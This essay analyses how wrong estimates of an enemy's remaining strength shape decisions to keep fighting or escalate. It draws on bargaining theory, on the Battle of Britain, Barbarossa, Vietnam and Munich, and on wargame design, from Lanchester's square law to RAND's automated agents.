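A state that expects its enemy to collapse soon has a reason to put off a settlement. Suppose B would now concede 0.7 of what they are fighting over. A can accept, or it can fight for another month and lose the equivalent of 0.05. If B collapses during the month, A gets everything, a gain of 0.3 over the settlement. If B holds out, A can still settle for 0.7. Fighting on is worthwhile if A puts the chance of collapse above 0.05/0.3, or about 17 percent, so A may fight on even if it thinks collapse is unlikely.

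Whether A stops depends on how it interprets failure. Suppose A starts out 60 percent sure that B is nearly exhausted, and thinks a nearly exhausted enemy has a 50 percent chance of collapsing in any month. The chance of collapse in the first month is then 30 percent, so A fights. If B holds out, A should become only 43 percent sure that B is nearly exhausted. The chance of collapse in the second month is then 21 percent, so A fights again. If B still holds out, the chance for the third month falls to 14 percent, and A should settle, having lost 0.1 without gaining anything.

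A leader who dismisses each month of resistance as the enemy's last effort will keep estimating a 30 percent chance, so he will have the same reason to continue every month. After six months he will have lost 0.3, the most he hoped to gain by refusing the deal.

A state that underestimates its enemy's remaining strength may keep fighting because it expects the enemy to collapse. It may escalate if it thinks a heavier attack would bring the collapse sooner. Such an attack also looks safer, because a nearly exhausted enemy could do little in return. If A thinks B has few missiles left, it will not worry much about B firing them at A's cities, and it may bomb targets it had previously left alone. But the same mistake can make A less likely to escalate if it expects B to collapse within weeks anyway, since A would then gain little by widening the war.

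The underestimated side may escalate too. Fearon suggested that a state in apparent decline might fight to show that it is stronger than others believe. In a war already under way, B could have a similar reason to launch a large attack just when A thinks B is finished.

### Overestimating the enemy

A state that overestimates its enemy's strength will usually be more willing to settle. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.45 when the true figure is 0.6. It will accept as little as 0.35, and B will still concede up to 0.7, so there is more room for a deal than if A had been right. A's mistake makes war less likely, but A may accept poor terms. Jervis thought that fear of losing control in a crisis, even if exaggerated, could have a similar benefit because it would keep states away from the brink of war.

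The same fear can lead to a pre-emptive strike, meaning an attack by a state that expects its enemy to attack first. Let pF be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and pS its chance if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least pF − cA, and B will keep it only if A's share is no more than pS + cB. In Fearon's model, no peace can hold if

pF − pS > cA + cB

Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does, and war still costs each side 0.1. Any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65 keeps the peace. If A overestimates B's forces in general, it might lower its estimates of both chances by 0.15, to 0.50 and 0.40. It would then think a share between 0.40 and 0.50 keeps the peace, so it could still look for a settlement.

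The danger comes when A overestimates how much damage B could do in a surprise attack. A might believe that its chance of winning was still 0.65 if it struck first but only 0.40 if B did. It would want a share of at least 0.55 to stay at peace, but would expect B to attack if A's share exceeded 0.50. A would conclude that no peace could last, and might strike first even though B had no intention of attacking.

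Fearon doubted that belief in the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about that advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July. He thought it more plausible that such beliefs narrow the range of possible deals and so make other disagreements more dangerous.

Jervis argued that a nuclear first strike could make sense only to leaders who thought war almost certain. Even in the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy put the chance of war at no more than 50 percent, and he seems to have meant any armed conflict rather than nuclear war specifically. But leaders may also take bad gambles to avoid a loss. Most people prefer a 20 percent chance of losing $55 to a certain loss of $10, although the gamble loses $11 on average. A leader who sees restraint as a certain loss may likewise choose an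 attack that has a small chance of avoiding any loss.

### Can two rational rivals both stay optimistic?

Fey and Ramsay argued that two rational states would not go to war just because both were optimistic. They illustrated this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins.

If Alice and Bob each consider what the other's willingness to play implies, neither will play. Suppose each starts out willing to play with a 4, 5 or 6. If Bob agrees to play, Alice can infer that he has at least a 4, so with a 4 she can at best tie. Bob can make the same inference, so neither will play with a 4. The same reasoning then rules out a 5. That leaves only a 6, and a player with a 6 can expect only to tie and pay a fee.

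When two states each have private reports on their own forces, each should treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence that the other is strong. Fey and Ramsay proved that in any game meeting their conditions, mutual optimism cannot lead rational states with the same initial beliefs to fight. Across all the situations in which they would fight, the two sides' average chances of winning must add up to one, as must their average shares of a settlement, so they cannot both expect to gain by fighting if fighting causes greater losses than settling.

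In the model, leaders avoid war even if they are irrational in some ways, such as ignoring bad news or failing to draw conclusions from silence. This result fails if leaders start with different beliefs that no difference in information can explain, such as a conviction that their own soldiers are braver. The theorem therefore does not rule out war caused by the nationalist moods that Blainey described.

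Slantchev and Tarar objected to one of the theorem's conditions. In Fey and Ramsay's games, either side can prevent war by choosing a negotiated settlement whose terms do not depend on how the two behave in the crisis. Suppose both states have full information, each has an even chance of winning, and each loses the equivalent of a quarter of the prize by fighting. War is then worth a quarter of the prize to each. If the settlement gives the first state four fifths and the second one fifth, the second would rather fight, but there is no war because the first can choose to negotiate and the second then has to accept its fifth.

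Someone can decline a bet they dislike, but a state that wants to avoid a war has to offer its enemy enough to make peace worthwhile. Standing firm is also weaker evidence of strength than accepting a bet, because a weak state may be bluffing.

Fey and Ramsay also objected to models like the one in which A makes a low offer. Once B rejects the offer, A knows that B is strong and would rather make a generous offer than fight, but the model's rules do not allow another offer. Slantchev and Tarar replied that this objection depends on the model having only two kinds of opponent. In their example, the opponent's chance of winning may be one quarter, one half or three quarters, so a rejection rules out only the weakest kind. A may still be optimistic enough to make a middling offer that the strongest kind would also reject.

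Slantchev and Tarar's account fits a war in progress better, because an attacker can stop firing but cannot make the enemy accept peace on terms that the enemy thinks worse than fighting. The dispute is also partly about the word "optimistic". In their basic model, the informed side counts as optimistic simply because it is strong and knows it, so only one side has to be wrong. Mistakes about remaining strength are usually one-sided in this way, since a state knows much more about its own stock than its enemy does. Still, Fey and Ramsay's argument implies that an attacker should not ignore an enemy's refusal of harsh terms, because an enemy that really was nearly spent would be more likely to accept them.

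None of this shows how often optimism has caused real wars. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* notes that optimism is hard to measure after the event. This makes the theory difficult to test against history.

### Fighting over future strength

States can agree on each other's present strength and still fight, because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain once that strength changes. Fearon called this a commitment problem. A rising state can promise not to use its future power to demand more, but no one can hold it to that promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are better.

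Suppose A's strikes have left B with 250 usable weapons and another 500 sealed in tunnels, and that both sides know this. A still has 1,125 weapons. Its chance of winning is 0.82 now, but would fall to 0.60 if a ceasefire gave B time to dig out the sealed weapons.

In Fearon's model, the prize yields a benefit in every period, and each state values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c the cost of war to the declining state. The declining state attacks if

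δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here B is the rising state, with p₁ = 0.18 and p₂ = 0.40. If δ is 0.9, the prize's total value is ten times its benefit in a single period, so a war that costs a tenth of that total has c = 1. The left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.01, so A fights on. A expects about 72 percent of the prize's total value from continuing the war. B can offer at most 55 percent, by giving A everything in the first period and half in each period after that, once B has recovered.

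A judges B's strength correctly in this example. If A had wrongly counted the sealed weapons as destroyed, it would have had no reason to fear B's recovery and might have agreed to a ceasefire. That ceasefire might not have lasted once B dug the weapons out and demanded better terms.

A mistake about B's recovery could also cause a war. If B could dig out only 30 weapons, its chance would rise to only 0.20, and A would do better to settle. But if A believed B could recover all 500, it would fight unnecessarily. A's error would be in its estimate of future repair and production, which is even harder to check than a count of the present stock.

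Fearon thought the commitment problem caused war more often than the fear of a surprise attack did. He cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But a rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. For example, B might surrender the sealed weapons if that would persuade A to stop.

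If A is fighting because it underestimates B, convincing evidence of B's strength should make A more willing to settle. But if it is fighting because it fears B's recovery, proof that B will recover gives it another reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies both explanations to a race to build AI far more capable than people and argues that the commitment problem is the greater danger.

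In a real war the two can be hard to separate. Jervis thought a state was especially likely to attack if it believed that it could win immediately, that diplomacy would probably fail and that its military position would get worse. He suspected that these beliefs reinforce each other. Leaders who see no hope in waiting may exaggerate their chances of a quick victory to avoid admitting that their problem has no solution. Their low estimate of the enemy would then be a result of their decision to fight, and correcting it might not change their minds.

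## Did such errors prolong or widen earlier wars?

Historians can be fairly sure that a wrong estimate mattered if a leader escalated because of it and reversed course on learning the truth. Wartime records rarely contain such clear evidence, so historians also check whether officials who had a more accurate estimate at the time advised a different course, and whether other motives would have led to the same decision.

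### Fighter Command in 1940

Germany could not safely invade Britain in 1940 until its air force, the Luftwaffe, had defeated RAF Fighter Command. In a report of 16 July, Colonel Beppo Schmid, the head of Luftwaffe intelligence, estimated that Britain had 900 first-line fighters, about 675 of them serviceable (ibiblio, *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain*). The estimate was reasonable, since the Government of Canada's *Unrealistic expectations* (2020) lists more than 600 front-line aircraft in Fighter Command. That article gives Schmid's estimate as 200, which does not match his report.

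Schmid's larger errors concerned production and losses. He thought British factories made 180 to 300 fighters a month and expected output to fall. They were making more than 400, according to the historian Horst Boog's paper in the RAF Museum's *The Battle Re-Thought*. German intelligence also claimed three or four times the real British losses during August and September. Fighter Command lost 290 aircraft between 19 August and 6 September. Three times that is 870, almost the whole force Schmid had counted in July. At 400 a month, British factories would have built about 250 fighters in those 19 days, enough to replace most of the real losses.

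By early September Schmid had subtracted the claimed kills from his starting figure, allowed too little for production, and concluded that Britain had only 150 to 300 fighters left. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, wrote in his despatch, published in The Gazette, that the German claims were simple to test because, if the figures were accurate, the Germans would be in London in a week.

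On 5 September Hitler ordered attacks on London and other large cities, and on the 7th the Luftwaffe turned from Fighter Command's airfields to the capital. Boog considers the low estimate of British fighter strength one of the reasons, because it suggested that the Luftwaffe could finish off the remaining fighters over London, where they would have to come up and fight. One air corps' orders for the first raid fit this account, since they called for an opening attack to draw the British fighters up early, so that they would be running out of fuel when the main force arrived. But the orders also assigned a wing of fighters to escort each wing of bombers, so the planners expected the city to be defended.

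The Luftwaffe's signals intelligence service had more accurate figures, and so did Field Marshal Hugo Sperrle, who commanded one of the two main air fleets and thought Fighter Command had 1,000 aircraft. But Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, sided with Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, who commanded the other fleet and claimed that Fighter Command was finished.

Retaliation explains the decision at least as well. On 24 August Hitler still forbade attacks on London. That night German crews bombed the London area by mistake, and the British responded with repeated raids on Berlin. On 31 August the Luftwaffe's operations staff told the air fleets to prepare a "reprisal" attack, and on 4 September Hitler publicly threatened to erase British cities. Boog warns that too few documents survive to reconstruct how the decision was made. The low estimate probably made an attack that Hitler wanted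 for other reasons look militarily sound.

The RAF Museum paper also disputes the common belief that the switch to London saved Fighter Command, which could have moved its squadrons beyond the range of German fighters. Fighter Command's main weakness was a shortage of pilots. It was 181 pilots short at the end of August but had a surplus of 38 by 12 October.

There is better evidence that the error prolonged the daylight offensive. Cloud hampered the defence of London after the first raid, and German intelligence officers mistook the weaker response for the start of the collapse they had predicted. On 16 September, a day after the Luftwaffe suffered heavy losses, Göring believed that four or five more days of fighting could finish Fighter Command. Hitler postponed the invasion the next day.

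By about November the Luftwaffe's staff knew that it had underestimated Fighter Command by 100 percent, presumably meaning that the true number was twice its estimate. Germany still continued the bombing through the winter, and on 18 December Hitler issued his directive for an attack on the Soviet Union. According to Boog, he did so partly to deprive Britain of its only potential ally on the continent. But German planning for an eastern campaign had begun that summer, before the air offensive failed.

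### Soviet divisions in 1941

German planners thought 130 to 140 divisions, each usually more than 10,000 soldiers, would be enough to destroy the Red Army and prevent it from recovering, according to a planning record in the Harvard Law School Library's Nuremberg collection. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. On 3 July General Franz Halder, chief of the German General Staff, wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to say the campaign had been won within fourteen days.

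On 11 August Halder wrote that Germany had underestimated "the Russian colossus". The army had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360, he noted, and whenever it destroyed a dozen, the Russians fielded another dozen. The historian Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, compares this entry with later research, which found that the Red Army had 401 divisions on 1 August after forming 144 and losing 46, so it must have started with about 300. Halder's figure of 200 was about 100 too low at the outset, and mobilisation added a net 100 or so in less than six weeks.

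The error in manpower was larger. The Germans believed the Red Army had two million men, but it had more than five million. They also overestimated the number of units near the frontier by 30 to 50 percent. They expected to destroy most of the Soviet army in the first battles, but fewer units were within reach than they thought, and the Soviets had far more men to replace their losses.

These estimates influenced the decision to invade. German intelligence reported that the Soviet Union lacked the reserves to replace its armies in the west, and the generals planned for a campaign of eleven to fourteen weeks, with barely enough supplies for that. They also assumed that the Soviet state would collapse after one heavy defeat. Megargee can explain that assumption only by their racism, since they regarded the Soviet population as inferior and its government as rotten. Their quick victory over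 France had also made them overconfident. A correct count of divisions might have made them plan for a longer war, but it might not have changed their belief that the Soviet state would collapse.

Halder's reaction after he corrected his estimate on 11 August supports this. He still wanted to attack Moscow, because he expected the Soviets to commit all their forces to its defence and lose them. On 1 September Hitler approved a strategic assessment that the Soviet Union might survive 1941. German forces then captured more than 600,000 men around Kiev, and in October another 685,000 on the way to Moscow. The army's chief supply officer wrote on 5 October that the "last great collapse" was near, but by the 24th he had decided that the war would not end that year.

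In November Halder proposed a further advance that would end at least 250 km east of Moscow. By then he was telling his colleagues that Soviet manpower was inexhaustible and that they had known this from the start. Officers from all three army groups objected. Two groups wanted to dig in for the winter, and the third thought it could try for Moscow but nothing more. Halder gave up the most distant goals but insisted on taking Moscow. When a supply officer warned about shortages, he replied that war also took a little luck.

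The senior generals had corrected their count of Soviet divisions but still believed the enemy was close to collapse, so they prolonged the offensive when there was a case for switching to the defensive. In late November German intelligence judged that the Soviets were too exhausted to attack. But the Soviets had 343 divisions and 98 separate brigades in the west, more than four million men, and in early December they launched a counteroffensive against German troops who had no prepared positions to fall back on.

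Hitler widened the war on 11 December by declaring war on the United States. Most of Germany's military leaders thought this would make little difference, because they expected to beat the Soviet Union in 1942 and then have the resources to hold off Britain and America. They were again underestimating the Soviets' remaining strength. But Hitler had long believed that war with America was inevitable, and Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor four days earlier, so he might well have declared war even with a better estimate of Soviet strength.

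Halder's diary needs some caution, because he edited it heavily after the war and had a reason to make himself look perceptive in August. However, he left in the 3 July entry, which makes him look foolish.

### Vietnam, 1967 to 1968

American commanders in Vietnam hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. In mid-1967 the US command, MACV, predicted that the crossover would come soon.

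MACV put enemy strength in South Vietnam at just under 300,000. CIA analysts thought the total was about 500,000, and one of them, Sam Adams, estimated 600,000. They disagreed mainly about the number of irregulars, meaning guerrillas, militia and part-time village defence forces. MACV had kept its count of irregulars at 112,760 for more than a year and a half, while CIA estimators thought there were 250,000 to 300,000.

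Adams noticed that MACV's total did not fit the reported losses. He recalled in a CBS interview, whose transcript the CIA has released, that the Viet Cong, the Communist forces in the South, seemed to be losing perhaps 150,000 casualties and 100,000 deserters a year. A force of 280,000 would have had to replace almost nine tenths of its members every year, while a force of 500,000 would have had to replace half, which was more plausible. The crossover calculation may also have been flawed. If the reported dead included part-time fighters, subtracting them from a total that left such people out would make the enemy seem to shrink too quickly.

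In September 1967 a CIA team went to Saigon to settle the matter. After three days of argument its leader, George Carver, accepted 249,000 for the enemy's forces, a separate 85,000 for its political organisation, and no figure for the irregulars in dispute. A national estimate in November put the enemy's military force at no more than 208,000, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 in the previous year's estimate. The two estimates used different categories, as the text explained, but senior readers mostly saw a falling total.

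*CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history published by the CIA, quotes cables in which American officials explained why they wanted a low estimate of enemy strength. General Creighton Abrams, MACV's deputy commander, warned that the press would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher one, because "we have been projecting an image of success". Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, had complained at the White House in March that MACV's intelligence staff was underestimating the enemy, but in September, according to another CIA analyst, he told Carver that the true figure was beside the point. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the total of 300,000 in Saigon, later admitted that he had never believed it.

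Harold Ford, who wrote the history, had worked on Vietnam at the CIA, so he was not a neutral judge, but the admissions from MACV's own officers support him. Carver continued to defend the compromise, arguing that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet offensive showed that the agreed figures were about right. This is weak evidence, because heavy losses can keep a force of any size from attacking again. The two sides could also reasonably disagree about whether to count untrained villagers who fought occasionally, and they never agreed on a true total. Edwin Moïse, a historian of the war, devoted most of two chapters of *The Myths of Tet* (2017) to the dispute.

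On 21 November General William Westmoreland, the head of MACV, told reporters that the enemy was certainly losing and that its strength was steadily declining. At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, Communist forces attacked throughout South Vietnam. The low count helped make the attack a shock, but American officials had also misjudged the enemy's intentions. In December the CIA's Saigon station had warned that captured documents called for an all-out offensive, but Carver had told the White House not to treat the warning as the agency's considered view.

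There is little evidence that the false total caused the United States to widen the war. The largest escalation, with sustained bombing and American ground troops, began in 1965, two years before the dispute. The leaders who chose it had received fairly accurate warnings. In November 1964 a government intelligence panel judged that the Viet Cong would fight on even if bombing severely damaged North Vietnam. In a Pentagon wargame that September, no amount of American pressure stopped the Communists.

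The low figure may have helped to prolong the war by hiding the failure of the strategy. Domestic pressure to show progress, especially with an election due in 1968, also explains both the false total and leaders' reluctance to change course. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had doubted MACV's claims since at least 1966, but the war continued. On 31 March 1968, two months after the Tet offensive, President Johnson cut back the bombing of the North and turned to negotiation. Unlike in 1940 and 1941, restraint followed when events exposed the error. But the offensive had also shaken public trust in the government, and Carver thought Johnson's decision was influenced by CIA studies of how little the bombing had achieved.

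### German air power in 1938

In September 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia, instead of going to war. British leaders feared that German bombers would devastate London within weeks. They misjudged both what bombing could do and how many bombers Germany had. Jervis lists the great overestimate of strategic bombing among the main mistakes made before the Second World War.

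The Luftwaffe's own studies show that it was far from able to deliver such a blow. In May 1939, eight months after the crisis, General Hellmuth Felmy held exercises for an air campaign against Britain. According to the ibiblio account, he found that Germany had too few bombers, that their range was too short and that their crews had too little training in instrument flying. The air staff concluded that terror attacks on London would not be catastrophic and would only strengthen the British will to resist. That summer, Schmid gave Göring a far more hopeful study, which Göring preferred. Felmy later lost his command after another discouraging report.

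Fear of bombing was one reason for restraint in 1938. Many British leaders also thought Hitler had limited aims that they could satisfy. They remembered the First World War and wanted time to rearm. Jervis thinks that if Britain and France had read Hitler correctly, they would have gone to war much sooner, while they still had the military advantage and might have won fairly quickly. On this view, the crucial mistake was about his intentions. But a government that understood his intentions might still have hesitated if it expected London to be destroyed.

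The overestimate made war less likely in 1938 but did not prevent it in 1939. If Jervis is right about the earlier balance, restraint may even have led to a longer war. Whether a historian concludes that an error reduced or increased violence can therefore depend on the end date they choose.

### Why studying only escalation misleads

Historians and political scientists study conflict more than peace, as Jervis noted, so they know much less about how accurately states judge each other when nothing happens. That makes it easy to exaggerate the effect of misjudgement. Suppose that in 160 of 200 disputes at least one side is too optimistic about its strength, and that a quarter of all disputes escalate whether or not anyone is too optimistic:

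| | Escalated | Did not escalate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one side too optimistic | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Neither side too optimistic | 10 | 30 | 40 |

A historian who studies only the 50 disputes that escalated will find false optimism in 80 percent of them and may conclude that it causes escalation, even though it has no effect in this example.

Now suppose false optimism has a large effect, so that only two of the 40 disputes without it escalate. Optimistic disputes are then five times as likely to escalate as the others. But a historian who studies only the disputes that escalated will find optimism in 40 of 42, or 95 percent. The difference between 80 and 95 percent is easy to miss in a small sample of wars, especially since researchers tend to look harder for mistakes after a disaster.

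A better comparison includes disputes in which a state misjudged its rival and held back, such as the crisis of 1938 and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. It also needs cases in which a state judged its rival correctly and escalated anyway.

To judge a single case, Jervis asks which mistakes, if corrected, would have led to peace. He thinks war between Britain and Hitler's Germany was inevitable even with accurate perceptions, because both sides preferred fighting to making the necessary concessions. In his account of 1914, misjudging the war's length and cost mattered more than misjudging who would fight. Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had known that it would face Britain, France and Russia together, but the governments might well have held back if they had known that the war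 would last four years.

Escalation can also come from a real conflict of interest, as Blainey argued about the Seven Years' War of the 1750s and 1760s. Britain and France began with limited violence because each underestimated the other's willingness to fight and expected a quick, easy success. These mistakes help explain why the war grew in steps, but in Blainey's view the two countries were competing for control of North America from the beginning.

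Statistical tests have the same problems. In a quantitative study of internal government memoranda from the 1914 crisis, Ole Holsti, Robert North and Richard Brody found pessimism where the theory of false optimism would predict confidence. Jervis cites the study with a warning about its method, and it covers only one crisis. Still, it suggests that leaders' public confidence is a poor measure of what they believed.

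Counting the loser of every war as falsely optimistic would make the test circular. A state may start a war it will probably lose if it thinks the alternative is worse. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because avoiding war would have meant giving up its domination of China, which its leaders equated with national survival. A sound test would need private estimates made before each decision, reliable later figures to compare them with, and disputes that did not escalate as well as those that did. It would also have to treat the start, length and widening of a war as separate outcomes, because an error can prolong a war without widening it.

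### Cause or excuse

In these cases a wrong estimate was more often one cause among several than the sole cause or an excuse. It contributed to the invasion of the Soviet Union and probably to the bombing of London, but German leaders had other strong motives for both and might have gone ahead even with a correct figure. The estimate most clearly used as an excuse was the 1967 total for enemy forces in Vietnam, which some of its defenders did not believe, although many American leaders sincerely thought the enemy was weakening. In 1938 a wrong estimate contributed to restraint. The case for error as a cause is strongest for decisions to keep fighting, as when Göring expected victory in another four or five days and Halder pressed on towards Moscow. Four famous cases cannot show how often such errors prolong or widen wars.

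## How do wargames represent remaining strength and mistakes about it?

Historians seldom have both a leader's estimate of a rival's remaining strength and the true figure. A wargame can supply both, because its designers set the true figure and can record what they tell each side.

### One turn of a game

Suppose two teams, Blue and Red, play in separate rooms while an umpire tracks both forces. At the start of a turn, Blue has 1,000 units and Red has 900. The umpire gives each team a report. Red's report is accurate, but Blue's lists only 500 Red units.

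Each team then writes its orders. Blue thinks it has twice Red's numbers, so it attacks. Red defends and sends out repair crews.

The umpire calculates the losses from the true figures. In this game each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit per turn, so Blue loses 90 units and Red loses 100. Red also repairs 40 units. The umpire updates the record and writes new reports. Blue learns its own losses exactly, but its crews claim 200 kills and nobody tells it about the repairs.

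| | Umpire's record of Red | Blue's report on Red | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of turn | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| Losses | −100 | −200 | |
| Repairs | +40 | none | |
| End of turn | 840 | 300 | 540 |

Blue's only clue to its mistake is that it lost 90 units, when it should have lost about 50 against a Red force of 500. If Blue knows the loss rate, it can work back to the true figure of 900. Otherwise, it may conclude that Red has 500 units that fight almost twice as well as expected.

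In an open-board game, both players see the same pieces, so neither relies on a separate report that could be wrong. A chess player can misread an opponent's plan but can see every piece the opponent has left. If Blue and Red played on a shared map that showed every unit's strength, Blue would see 900 units and could not make the mistake. Some board games hide part of this information. In Stratego, each player can count the opponent's pieces but cannot see their ranks.

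If a wargame keeps its record of actual strength separate from the reports players receive, players can misjudge a rival's strength but won't necessarily do so, since a report can be vague without being biased. To study misjudgment, a designer has to build in a consistent error, such as crews who always claim twice the damage they inflicted.

As early as 1824, the younger von Reiswitz's Prussian wargame separated a side's actual strength from what its opponent knew of it by having the umpire put on the map only the troops that the other side could see.

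### How umpires calculate losses

Reiswitz's umpires used dice and tables of losses, and many games still do. The umpire finds the ratio of the two forces in the table, rolls a die and reads off the result. This simplified table gives an attacker's losses:

| Die roll | Attacking at two to one | Attacking at about one to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 or 6 | none | 5% |

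Blue thinks it is attacking at two to one, but the true ratio is close to even, so the umpire uses the right-hand column. If Blue loses 5 or 10 percent of its force, it learns nothing about Red's strength, because each of those losses has a one in three chance at either ratio. Only a 15 percent loss would expose the mistake, and if the ratio stayed the same, Blue would have about a 20 percent chance of fighting four turns without one. Because losses depend on dice, players also have a reason to blame bad luck when their estimate is wrong.

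Designers can use a formula instead of a table. The best known comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote about air power in 1914. He considered a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit, so that each side's losses depend on how many enemy units are still firing:

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units, and b and r are the rates at which one Blue or one Red unit destroys the enemy. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. If the two sides are equally effective and Blue fights until Red has nothing left, the number of Blue survivors is

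√(B₀² − R₀²)

where B₀ and R₀ are the starting numbers. This is Lanchester's square law. A commander with 1,000 units who believes the enemy has 500 expects √(1,000,000 − 250,000), or about 866, to survive. If the enemy really has 900, about 436 will survive. The enemy is 1.8 times as large as the commander thought, but his losses are more than four times as high, at 564 instead of 134. If the enemy has 1,100 units, he loses his whole force and about 458 enemy units survive.

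The error grows so quickly because a larger enemy force fires more shots and also takes longer to destroy, so it keeps firing for longer. For the same reason, units in a force half the size must each be four times as effective to fight on equal terms.

The square law assumes that units can see their targets and shift their fire to the survivors. Under this rule, 1,000 units that destroy 900 equally effective ones have about 436 left. If the designer instead assumes that units have to fight one against one, both sides lose equal numbers and the larger side has only 100 left.

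Designers have limited historical evidence to guide that choice. In 1991 two RAND analysts, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal, questioned the accuracy and validity of the methods behind the US Defense Department's combat models and called this the "base of sand" problem. The Dupuy Institute, which studies combat modelling, judged in a post that many of their questions remained unaddressed 25 years later.

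### The Midway game of 1942

Umpires can overrule the dice, as one did in early May 1942 when Japan's Combined Fleet rehearsed its plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, presided. Two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, described the game in their book *Midway* (1955).

Okumiya had been one of the umpires. When land-based American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers in the game, he rolled the dice and ruled that they had scored nine hits and sunk Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so that Kaga sank but Akagi was only slightly damaged. Kaga then reappeared in the next part of the game, which covered later operations against New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle a month later, the Americans sank Akagi, Kaga and two other carriers.

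Ugaki's first ruling has a reasonable defence, though writers often describe it as a commander rigging a game to protect his plan. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without hitting any of them, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Nine hits by land-based bombers was therefore an unlikely result, and a presiding officer may reasonably correct an extreme roll.

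Bringing Kaga back is harder to defend. An organiser may restore a ship so that officers can practise the next operation, but the game then cannot show whether the fleet would have enough strength left for it. Ugaki changed the game's record rather than a team's report, so everyone who planned the later attacks was working with a carrier that the umpires had already sunk.

The story also depends heavily on one book, by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida had misdescribed important parts of the battle. Okumiya's role as umpire makes the account of the game more credible, but it is not evidence of Ugaki's motive.

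### How escalation enters a game

The simplest method is to let the players decide freely. Lytwyn saw this as the main advantage of human games, since a computer model is limited to preloaded responses. His teams' contingency plans also save time, because the control team can carry them out without consulting the players again. For example, Blue might think Red has few aircraft left and order an attack on Red's airfields if Red shells a port. When Red shells the port, the control team carries out the attack, even if Blue's estimate is out of date.

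A fixed menu of choices makes wargame results easier to compare, but it can also make them hard to interpret. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game that participants played before a workshop at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Each participant played the United States in wars with Russia, North Korea and China, while AI played the adversaries and allies. At three points the participant had to choose whether to escalate, de-escalate, sustain operations or terminate the conflict. The organisers collected 106 complete games but found the choices hard to interpret. Players understood the options differently, so two who chose to escalate could have very different attacks in mind, and many players wanted to do different things in different regions.

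Other designers use a ladder of steps. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published a ladder of 44 rungs in 1965, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. A designer can number the rungs and record how far the players climb. Davis and Stan (1984), in *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, thought the ladder unsuitable for coding a game. It measures only the level of violence, so it cannot show that a war is nuclear at sea and conventional in Europe. It also encourages designers to assume that states climb one rung at a time. A state that thinks its enemy is nearly finished might instead try to end the war with one very large attack.

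Davis and Stan replaced the escalation ladder with a grid of regions and types of fighting. They used the grid to list 19 states of conflict, from crises to all-out nuclear war, and planned to write rules for moving between them. There are 342 possible moves, so analysts would start with the most plausible.

A designer can also make a side escalate automatically when some number passes a limit. Suppose Blue will bomb Red's cities once Red has fewer than 400 units left to hit back with. At the end of the turn described earlier, Red had 840 units and Blue believed it had 300. The program orders the bombing if it applies the rule to Blue's report, but not if it applies it to the true figure in the umpire's record. Using the true figure therefore means that errors in the reports cannot cause escalation in that game.

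Some designers add chance to their wargames. Lytwyn suggested asking experts how likely each step in a crisis would be if the previous step had already happened. If they gave each of three successive steps an even chance, the whole sequence would have a one in eight chance. Davis and Stan let a few critical decisions depend on probabilities, but the number of possible games grows quickly. If two sides each have three such decisions with two outcomes each, an analyst needs to run 64 games to see every combination.

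### RAND's automated model

In the 1980s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, built a wargame in which computer programs could replace all the human teams. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) explained that automation would let analysts study many scenarios instead of one. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) described a working prototype.

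One program, the Force Agent, acted as the umpire. It tracked forces worldwide and calculated the results of combat. The Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and its allies, the Blue Agent for the United States and NATO, and the Green Agent for other countries. Software filtered the information that the Red and Blue Agents received, partly so that neither side had access to everything the other knew.

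In Davis and Stan's design, each war plan came with limits on quantities such as the rate of advance, losses and the nuclear weapons still available. An agent kept to its plan as long as these quantities stayed within the limits. If one went outside them, the agent reviewed the situation and considered whether to escalate, de-escalate or spread the war to another region. It then chose a new plan from a stock of what RAND called "analytic war plans".

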